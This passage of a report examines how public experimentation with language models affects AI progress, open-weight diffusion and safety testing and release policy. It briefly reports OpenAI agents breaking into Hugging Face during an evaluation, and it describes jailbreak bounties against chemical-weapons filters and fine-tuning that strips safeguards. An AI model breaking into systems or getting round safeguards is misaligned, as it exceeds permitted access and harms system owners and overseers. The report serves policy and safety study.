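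Reasoning models fit the speedup better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models described those three better than the alternatives it tested. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI also estimated that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

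The match isn't perfect, since the estimated break came five months before the first reasoning model. Some of the early rise came from conventional models such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 132.3 in May 2024. Epoch AI also notes that, at about the same time, laboratories used more reinforcement learning and their models used more computing to answer each question.

The three measures on which progress accelerated mostly involve mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers there, so a laboratory can train a model on millions of attempts without input from users. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, gives models no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Laboratories have trained their models less for these conditions, but there was also too little early data to detect a change reliably.

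The public can claim some credit for the acceleration, because reasoning models grew out of chain of thought and customers helped pay for the computing. But if AI Dungeon's players brought reasoning models forward by three months, they made the acceleration start three months earlier without making the later trend steeper. To make it steeper, outsiders would have had to keep supplying improvements to reasoning models, and there is little sign that they did.

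Going from 8 to 15 points a year on the index doesn't strictly mean that AI improved almost twice as fast. A forum post, *General capability*, points out that the size of a point depends on the assumptions behind the index, much as 15 points of IQ needn't mean the same increase in intelligence everywhere on the scale. The index also scores models and not what people build around them, so it could miss much of the public's contribution to useful applications.

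Future data may help distinguish between the explanations. *METR time horizons now 10x year* links the recent pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training uses a sizeable share of labs' computing power. If progress slows while more people than ever are experimenting, it will be even harder to attribute the acceleration to public experimentation.

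The laboratories' own AI may reduce the time that outsiders' discoveries save. According to Globaia, METR assessed in November 2026 how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company's progress had about doubled. METR warned that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. If a laboratory's pace has doubled, an outsider's technique that brings a gain of 5 saves it four months of progress instead of eight, and the laboratory will probably find the same technique sooner itself.

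## How quickly do the discoveries spread, and to whom?

A teacher who finds a better way to mark essays with a language model does little for education until other schools can do the same. They can buy or download the model she used and copy her prompt in a minute, but they may also need her sense of when the model has misjudged a pupil, which takes practice. Within months, the best models' abilities reach people who want to modify a model. A technique can spread in days, but skilled use spreads much more slowly.

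### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone with an account can use most closed models as soon as they come out. People who want to change a model's weights have to wait for an equally good open-weight model. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this wait had averaged four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the best score on its Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores have wide margins of error, Epoch AI recalculated them many times on resampled test results and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. This standard is lenient, and the wait rose to six months when Epoch AI required a higher score outright. For example,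 Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers can't see, and laboratories don't always release their best models. On the other hand, testers often run open-weight models on other companies' servers, which may not run them as well as the developer would.

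Hacking is the best-studied single skill. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warned that its results don't measure other capabilities, and that closed models had since made some of their largest jumps in hacking ability.

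Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has newer estimates from Epoch AI's own tests.

| Skill | How far open-weight models trailed | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard | May 2026 |
| Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | Summer 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

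A lag of a few months can still mean a big difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### What falling prices add

Cheaper models let people experiment more. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so $100 would pay for 8 attempts with Opus or 357 with DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 saved less, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These figures use advertised prices and leave out tasks that only the more expensive model could solve reliably.

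People can also run increasingly good models at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models released a year or less before.

Training has also become cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

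### Who gets a new capability first?

Pilz and colleagues attribute falling training costs to better chips, which perform more calculations for the same money, and better methods, which produce a better model from the same number of calculations. Lower costs have what they call an access effect, meaning that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality, and a performance effect, meaning that everyone can train a better model for the same money.

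Suppose a new capability costs $100 million to train today. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the number of calculations a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the number needed to train an image classifier halves every nine months. Together, these trends multiply effective compute per dollar by about 3.6 a year (1.41 × 2.52). The table shows how much effective compute three developers with fixed budgets could afford, where 1 is the amount the capability needs.

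| Time | Cost of the capability | Laboratory ($100 million) | Start-up ($10 million) | Hobbyists ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 years | $7.9 million | 13 | 1.3 | 0.001 |
| 4 years | $620,000 | 161 | 16 | 0.02 |
| 8 years | $3,800 | 26,000 | 2,600 | 2.6 |

The start-up can afford the capability after about 22 months and the hobbyists after a little over seven years. By then the laboratory has 10,000 times its initial effective compute, so it will probably have found new capabilities that nobody else can afford. If the laboratory also doubles its budget every two years, as large companies have in the past, its lead over the start-up grows from 22 months to 28 months after two years.

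The example assumes that better methods help everyone equally. But laboratories now keep many of their methods secret, and the biggest improvements in training seem to have helped large training runs most. Small developers therefore probably gain less than the table shows.

But open-weight models trail by months rather than years, because hobbyists can download a model trained by a company with a large budget. Such companies benefit from the access effect too. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier, and Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher on the index.

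Pilz and colleagues expect the range of uses to widen considerably once individuals and small groups have a capability, because their interests are more varied than those of companies. They also expect small developers to catch up where better performance stops being useful. Programs could already recognise over 99% of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so the best-funded developers had little left to gain. But in trading or law, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot, because the aim is to beat an opponent.

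### Will the gap close?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns to compute will eventually leave the richest companies with little advantage, even if they increase their compute exponentially faster than everyone else. Suppose a model's error rate on short questions halves whenever its effective compute grows tenfold, and that a laboratory's model starts with an error rate of 10% and a start-up's with 40%. After effective compute grows 1,000-fold for both models, their error rates are 1.25% and 5%, and the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 3.75. Even if the laboratory's model made no errors at all, it would be only 5 points ahead.

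According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a follow-up to that work, the convergence depends on how compute translates into a score, not on the subject of the test. The convergence appears in measures such as how well a model predicts text, and in tests where scores level off near a maximum.

The gap between the two models can widen on long tasks even as it narrows on short questions. If the same error rates apply to each step of a 20-step job, the laboratory's model starts with a 12% chance of finishing without a mistake and the start-up's has almost none. After the 1,000-fold growth, the chances are 78% and 36%, so the gap has grown from 12 points to 42. It would shrink again later, but a start-up that sells agents could be at a disadvantage for years.

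Epoch AI's estimates of the general lag show no sign so far that it is shrinking. AISI's hacking results did show the gap narrowing, but over only about a year.

### How techniques spread

Once someone publishes a technique as code, others can copy it with almost no effort. The technique posted on Reddit for improving LLaMA's handling of long texts changed three lines of code, and anyone with the program could try it that day. People can also download scaffolds and fine-tuned models from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face instead of rebuilding them from a description. Even so, large developers have taken very different amounts of time to publish work that used or resembled outsiders' techniques.

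| Technique | Outsiders published it | A large developer followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | July 2020 | Google's paper, January 2022 | 18 months |
| Blocking words that break a format | July 2023 | OpenAI's Structured Outputs, August 2024 | 13 months |
| Muon | October 2024 | Moonshot's paper, February 2025 | 4 months |
| Longer context windows | June 2023 | Alibaba's Qwen 7B, 2023 | A few months |

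AI Dungeon's players had only transcripts and screenshots as evidence for chain of thought, whereas the other three techniques came with code that developers could test. But code didn't guarantee quick adoption, since OpenAI took over a year to offer reliably formatted output. These delays are also based on when a company published something, and it may have started using the technique earlier or had the idea independently.

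Most people benefit from a technique only after a developer builds it into a product. Someone who has never heard of chain of thought still gets better answers from a model that writes out its steps automatically. A built-in technique reaches far more people than a forum post, but gives them less reason to experiment. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed a manager whose employer had installed an AI search tool. He only typed queries into it, and thought learning more would be "a massive waste of my time".

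### Why skilled use spreads slowly

A product can make good prompting less important, but users still have to know which jobs to give it. Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 professionals about how they learned this, and many relied on coworkers. A software engineer hadn't thought of having AI write unit tests, which check that small parts of a program work, until someone mentioned it at a weekly meeting. A copywriter said learning was much quicker when several people tried a tool and shared what worked.

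Others had reasons to keep quiet about using AI. A social media manager used it to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't tell her, so she didn't learn that she could have fixed it the same way. She thought he was a genius, and he liked that people would keep coming to him for help. A cybersecurity engineer hid her use because her employer's rules were still in draft. A trainee solicitor avoided the subject with older colleagues who looked down on AI.

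Some people hid their use of AI out of pride rather than shame. They saw removing the signs of AI from their work as proof of their own expertise. Others were willing to talk about their methods, but nobody was interested.

In December 2024 and January 2025, Xia and colleagues interviewed people who used AI at work at least once a week. The interviews explain why people hide what they know, but this sample can't show how common that is, and attitudes may have changed since.

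It is easier to ask strangers for help online. In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) collected 122,506 Reddit conversations about AI from between April 2022 and February 2025. The conversations came from 80 forums, mostly for artists and people who make images with AI. About 70% of the posts were about getting the tools to work, including complaints, installation, customisation and prompts.

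Liu and colleagues also read 900 conversations closely and classed 372 as about practical use of the tools. Of these, 284 were requests for help and only 20 were mainly about sharing a prompt. Another 80 or so conversations from the sample involved tutorials, code, feedback and other help for the community. The researchers sampled equally from six broad topics, so these counts don't give the exact mix of conversations on Reddit. They also don't show how many people got a useful answer.

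Practice seems to help too. Anthropic has reported that experienced users of Claude tend to get better results than new ones, though part of the difference may be that people who got poor results stopped using Claude.

Businesses have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about half between October 2025 and September 2026. At the survey's rate, it would take almost five more years for half of firms to use AI. However, the survey counts a shop with two employees the same as a company with 20,000, and an owner may answer no because the staff haven't mentioned that they use AI.

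### What is holding people back?

One explanation is that language models suit individuals better than organisations. Karpathy, who argued that individuals benefited first, adds that organisations have to connect models to old software, follow legal and security rules, and have less room for error. An employee who relies on a fact the model invented could lose their job. Large organisations also have internal politics and resistance to change. This explanation fits the contrast between ChatGPT's growth and the Census figures, as well as employees' use of AI before their employer has a policy.

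Karpathy expected individuals to lose this advantage once money could buy a much better model. On Epoch AI's index, paying more doesn't yet get you a much better one. OpenAI's more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, a difference well within the margin of error. But a rich company can run thousands of agents at once, so it can get more done even if each agent is no better than anyone else's.

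Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a technology spreads only as fast as people and institutions can change how they work. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factories around electric power. This argument explains why firms' adoption has grown slowly, and why programmers with AI tools write far more code but release only somewhat more software. It explains the rapid growth of ChatGPT and OpenClaw less well, though people could start using both without reorganising anything.

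People who believe in a large capability overhang put more weight on ignorance. Steinberger thought people mainly lacked imagination about how to use existing models. The engineer who hadn't thought of unit tests is a small example, as are the Reddit users who asked whether a tool could do something at all. Such questions made up 22.5% of the requests for help that Liu and colleagues examined. But Auto-GPT's users had plenty of imagination and were limited by a model that wasn't good enough, so what looks like an unused capability may not exist.

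These explanations differ most in what they predict would happen if everyone learned the best techniques tomorrow. People would get much more done within weeks if ignorance is the main obstacle, but if organisations are, trained employees would still have to wait for approval, checks and new routines. Each explanation probably holds for some people. An illustrator who works alone can use a new technique the same evening, while a nurse who reads about one may need the hospital's permission. Public experimentation is therefore likely to speed up useful applications most among people who can change how they work without asking anyone.

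## What does it mean for safety and for how models are released?

A developer that tests a model before release measures what the model can do with the prompts, tools and scaffolds that the testers know about. If users later find better ones, the model becomes more capable without any change to its weights, and the test results go out of date. The new ability may be useful, such as marking essays, or dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack, and the developer may learn of it only after release.

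### Why a reassuring test proves little

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes what developers can and can't predict about a model. Average performance improves smoothly with size, so a company can plan its spending. But particular abilities can appear abruptly, and some stay unknown until somebody happens to type the right input.

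To show this, the Anthropic researchers chose a task their models weren't built for. They gave models of different sizes short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time. COMPAS, a program designed for the purpose, was right 66% of the time. The model was also biased. When the descriptions mentioned race, wrong predictions of reoffending were 2.21 times as common for Black defendants as for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Ganguli and colleagues thought nobody should use a language model for this task. They were worried because the ability had appeared without warning as the models got larger, and larger models probably had others like it.

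In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) wrote that he knew of no test or analysis that could rule out a surprise like chain of thought, where users bring out an important ability that the developer wasn't aware of. A model that passes a well-designed test probably has the ability being tested, but one that fails may only have needed a different prompt. A safety test clears a model when the model fails a dangerous task, so the model may still be able to do that task if prompted differently. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak (2024) similarly concluded from the 19 months between GPT-3's paper and Google's that it may not be possible to assess a model's abilities reliably before release.

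Once a technique is public, testers can add it to their own methods, so in principle each surprise should happen only once, but laboratories have been slow to do this. In October 2024, after a year under its first safety policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some of its tests for dangerous abilities had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, or picking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). Chain-of-thought prompting had by then been famous for more than two years. Anthropic judged that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team said instead that the tests had underestimated the models significantly, but that this didn't matter because the models were so far from the danger thresholds, a defence that gets weaker as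 models approach them.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, shows how much can depend on the set-up. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, and then reach the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that people needed.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when a game gets long. The table gives some results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

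| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the better one. Even without extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher with the better harness than its best result with the Standard one, and for less money. If these games measured a dangerous skill and a company had decided to add safeguards at 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether it released the model freely or held it back.

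The second harness relies on features that OpenAI designed and already used in its products, so this was not a discovery by the public. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two features raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

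OpenAI's own safety testers would presumably have used the better settings, so the 37-point gap exaggerates what a laboratory would miss about its own model. The gap is more relevant to outside testers, such as government institutes, who may use one generic harness for every company's models. ARC Prize has a good reason to use a shared harness, since it allows fair comparisons between companies, but safety testing needs a worst-case estimate.

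Comparing scores from different harnesses can also distort how fast progress appears. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% spread through the press, including its own earlier coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, while Astra's 99.9% came from a different harness. Astra's improvement over Sol is still large, but the change of harness accounted for more than a third of the apparent jump.

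Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, offers a closer example of outsiders enhancing a finished model. Its developers connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to a program that stored every move in a text file and let the model search the file and write its own scripts. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score with the model's official 30.16%. The two scores aren't comparable, because the developers measured their own, apparently on the 25 public games, while the official score comes from games that ARC Prize keeps private. The model also had tools that ARC Prize's human players lacked, and it wrote 734 scripts. Even so, people without access to the model's weights seem to have made it perform far better than it did on the standard test, and they published the code.

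### What margin do the laboratories leave?

A developer can allow for later discoveries by leaving a safety margin, which means treating a model as dangerous before it reaches the danger threshold. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for a margin of a factor of 6 in effective compute. To maintain it, the company would test a model each time effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

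Anthropic chose a factor of 6 because it was larger than 4, so that training could continue safely while the tests ran. This stated reason has little to do with what users might discover. If a model had grown by almost a factor of 4 since its last test, only a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) would remain for new techniques. Davidson and colleagues, who stressed how many different actors can enhance a released model, found that most of the enhancements they studied were worth more than a factor of 5.

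The margin was also hard to measure. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the factor of 6. Its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The revised policy replaced the number with a judgement about whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A large public might produce such advances, so the assessment leaves out the hardest part of the problem.

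The revision also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique from 2024, called this weaker than the original commitment. Anthropic argued that rushing makes tests worse, citing an evaluation it had finished three days late because its staff were still improving their methods. If a new technique is equally likely to appear at any time, the longer interval raises the average wait until the next test from six weeks to three months, but a hurried test might miss the technique's effect altogether.

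The policy has since changed again. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no numerical margin for later enhancements in its main text. Anthropic says there that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has publicly deployed. If Anthropic tries the newest public techniques on those models, this may deal with late discoveries better than a fixed margin would, because the company has to re-examine models that are already in use.

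OpenAI is more explicit about the problem but no more precise. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. (The same idea appears in its 2025 safety framework, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes.) OpenAI then applies "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figure for them. It wrote the governance framework partly to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which likewise tells developers to allow for improvements after the assessment and lets them decide how much.

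Instead of using a number, OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. It did so in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. This precaution is useful for a model that tests close to the threshold, but not for one that appears to be far below it, as GPT-3 appeared to be very bad at arithmetic.

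To base its margin on evidence, a laboratory could start from the measured gains. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a margin of 5 means that a model needs stronger safeguards about 8 months of progress before it reaches the threshold, and a margin of 20 means about 14 months. No company is eager to adopt a generous margin because it requires those safeguards so much earlier. These figures are uncertain, because nobody has published gains for the dangerous tasks themselves.

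GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts twelve companies that now have frameworks of this general kind, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on them. The missing basis for the margin is therefore now a problem for more than one company.

### How outsiders make models safer

People who discover what a model can do also discover its flaws. Users find some by accident, as when their complaints helped OpenAI notice that GPT-4o had become too flattering. Companies also organise searches for flaws.

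In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a new system of filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a single method that worked for all eight. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

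A smaller group of 183 invited people had earlier spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a previous version, and none of them found a universal method. The two groups spent similar amounts of time, and the earlier version was easier to defend because it also refused many harmless requests, so the comparison doesn't show that the larger crowd was better. It does show that the invited experts' failure to find a universal method didn't settle whether one could be found. Anthropic now hopes to make such programmes less necessary. One goal in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is for a team of its own staff to find more weaknesses than all the participants in its paid programmes combined.

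Some research requires access to a model's weights. With an open-weight model, outsiders can examine its internals for the causes of its behaviour, measure how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards, and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. They can't count on repeating an experiment on a model that runs on a company's own computers, because the company can change or retire it. Bowman called the trend towards secrecy an obstacle to scientific study, although he worked partly for Anthropic, which doesn't release its weights. When Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022, the largest freely available models had between 6 and 20 billion parameters, while companies had models of up to 530 billion. Because some abilities appear only in large models, academics were often studying models too small to show the problems they wanted to understand. Open-weight models now trail the best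 closed ones by months, which strengthens both this argument for openness and the worry about what such models can do.

A third benefit is that society has time to adjust. Under a policy it calls "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases a series of gradually better models rather than developing a very powerful one in secret. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that this lets people, governments and institutions see what is coming, adapt the economy and write laws. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the models inside the laboratories were "not that far ahead" of what people could use for free. She thought this was unlike the history of other technologies, and that it gave people an intuitive sense of AI's capabilities and risks.

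Her description fits chatbots in 2024 better than it fits Astra, whose full hacking ability only a small group can use. Gradual release also depends on people learning from each step before the next, but ChatGPT's success made competitors hurry. And people can't learn by experience from a harm too large to survive or repair. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes past releases as an important source of information, but adds that new kinds of severe risk may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened.

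For milder risks, monitoring models after release may be the only method available. OpenAI is still working out how to assess whether a model could help manipulate public opinion, and it thinks monitoring may address this risk better than testing before release. Whether a campaign persuades voters depends on the voters as much as on the model.

### What a developer can't watch or take back

Public experimentation also gives new techniques to people who want to do harm, and careless experimenters can cause damage by accident, as OpenClaw's exposed installations showed.

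How much a developer can do about this depends mainly on where the model runs. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection for its hosted models. It would decide who gets which kind of access, filter prompts and answers in real time, analyse conversations afterwards, and respond quickly when somebody got past the safeguards. A small, cheap model could scan everything and pass suspicious cases to a better one. If users discover a dangerous technique, a company with such a system can look for people using the technique, retrain its filters or withdraw the model.

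Once people have a model's weights, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. Suppose 100,000 people download a model and one in 10,000 of them is trying to cause serious harm. The company would have a chance of spotting those ten people on a hosted service, but it can't see what anyone does with the model on a private machine. It can publish a safer version, but the ten can keep the old one. Meta could not recall LLaMA after the leak, and each technique discovered since then for improving old models also works on those copies.

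Some of the danger comes from inside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's controls. The first is Astra's ability, and the second is an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's own agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation. No release policy could have prevented the break-in, because the agents were working inside OpenAI.

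### Choosing who can experiment

Developers and governments have tried several ways to keep the benefits of public experimentation while limiting the harm. These approaches differ in what they let people try, so they also affect how much the public can contribute to progress.

| Policy | What outsiders can try | What it prevents or delays | Work it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Anything, but with weaker versions first | Early use of the strongest version | DeepTabNine's tool for completing code |
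| Structured access | Prompts, scaffolds and the developer's own fine-tuning service | Studying or changing the weights; use that the developer can't see | Chain of thought, Auto-GPT |
| Open weights | Anything, including removing safeguards | Nothing once the weights are out | Longer context windows |
| Restricted functions | Everything except a few dangerous uses | Work in those fields by people without approval | OpenClaw |
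| EU rules on modifiers | Anything, with legal duties for very large modifications | Large modifications without documentation | YaRN |

None of these policies would have affected Muon, because its inventors trained small models from scratch and needed nobody's permission. Developers can restrict experiments on their own models much more easily than experiments on AI in general.

OpenAI used **staged release** for GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months. At each stage it could look for misuse before releasing a larger version, which it couldn't take back. But a small version may reveal little about a large one. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the full 175-billion version got 80%. Anyone who had tested only the small versions would have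 concluded that the model couldn't add. Staging still gave OpenAI time to work with outside researchers and watch for abuse. In November 2019 it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could take that as proof that the caution had been unnecessary, but nobody knew in February, when the release began, how it would turn out.

**Structured access** means that people use a model that runs on the developer's computers, as they did with GPT-3. The developer can withdraw access, and most of the experimentation that costs nothing can still happen. But structured access doesn't confine people to approved uses. Ganguli and colleagues described the game AI Dungeon as a back door to the whole of GPT-3, because players could get it to discuss any topic. OpenAI could at least see the traffic and set conditions for the game's developer, which it couldn't have done if it had released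 the weights.

A more serious objection is that the company decides who may examine its product. A researcher who expects to find something embarrassing to the company must ask it for access. Companies have responded by giving vetted researchers special access and by arranging outside reviews. Under Anthropic's current policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, see its Risk Report with almost nothing removed, and publish their comments. But the company is required to arrange such a review only if a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information, or if the trust that oversees Anthropic requests one. These reviews provide real scrutiny, but a few people examining a few documents can't replace thousands of users trying things that no reviewer would think of.

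### Open weights and marginal risk

Open weights allow the most experimentation and can't be withdrawn, so the decision to release them matters more than any later one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging that decision by marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already cause with closed models, search engines and other existing tools.

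Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of open models. An analyst names a specific threat, works out how serious it already is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the threat, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. For example, a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails adds little risk if criminals already write good ones and the main defence is a filter that blocks suspicious links. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, they found that most had skipped some of the steps. The evidence was too thin to show whether the marginal risk was large or small.

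Marginal risk can add up unnoticed. If each of ten releases raises a danger by 10% over the one before, each increase looks modest, but together they multiply the danger by 2.6. Each developer can also justify its own release by pointing to the others. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic accepts a version of this reasoning for its own closed models. It argues that if one careful company stopped while the rest went on, the least careful would set the pace. But it also commits to say so when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small, and it requires its board and its oversight trust to approve any report in which the marginal argument plays a major part. No comparable rules bind developers of open-weight models in general, so these checks address the problem only where a company adopts them.

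An estimate of marginal risk also has to account for discoveries made after release. It should compare what people will be able to do with the weights over several years, as techniques improve, with what they could have done without the weights. An analyst in 2023 could have compared LLaMA with a search engine and found little difference, but the marginal risk over several years may be larger than it looked on the day of release. It may also be smaller, because better models will be available and defenders will have learned too.

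### Restricting one ability

OpenAI released Astra widely but held back part of it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking in the *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking ability. The general version went first to selected organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and to developers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

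This approach permits nearly everything the public has done with language models so far, including writing prompts, building agents and selling products. It excludes unapproved work on hacking, including much defensive work. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need a flaw-finding tool more than a large bank does, but the bank is more likely to get approval. Attackers can wait for an open-weight model with the same ability, which recent estimates put four to seven months behind.

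The reply is that the restriction is meant to provide those months. If the approved group finds and repairs the most important flaws before comparable open-weight models appear, attackers will have less to exploit. That depends on whether the group includes the software's maintainers, and OpenAI has said it plans to widen access. The restriction has another, less obvious drawback. With only a small group experimenting, fewer people will find out how well Astra can hack with better scaffolds and tools. Some of those discoveries may then come when an open-weight model reaches the same level and everyone can look for them at once.

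### Rules for people who modify a model

The EU regulates some experimenters directly. Its AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission explained in July 2025 guidelines when somebody who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. The main criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

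Almost no public experimentation comes near that threshold. Fine-tuning for the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, so most such projects would need more than 33 times as much compute to count. Prompts and scaffolds involve no training. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the threshold at first.

The rule therefore protects hobbyists, but compute is a poor guide to danger. An enhancement that uses little compute can improve a model a great deal, and fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can use even less. A test based on what the modified model can do would target danger more directly. But it would require every student who modifies a model to run evaluations that the laboratories themselves find difficult, and many would give up or ignore the law. The Commission's criterion at least lets people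 know in advance whether it applies to them. It leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer, who has to foresee what thousands of strangers will do with the model.
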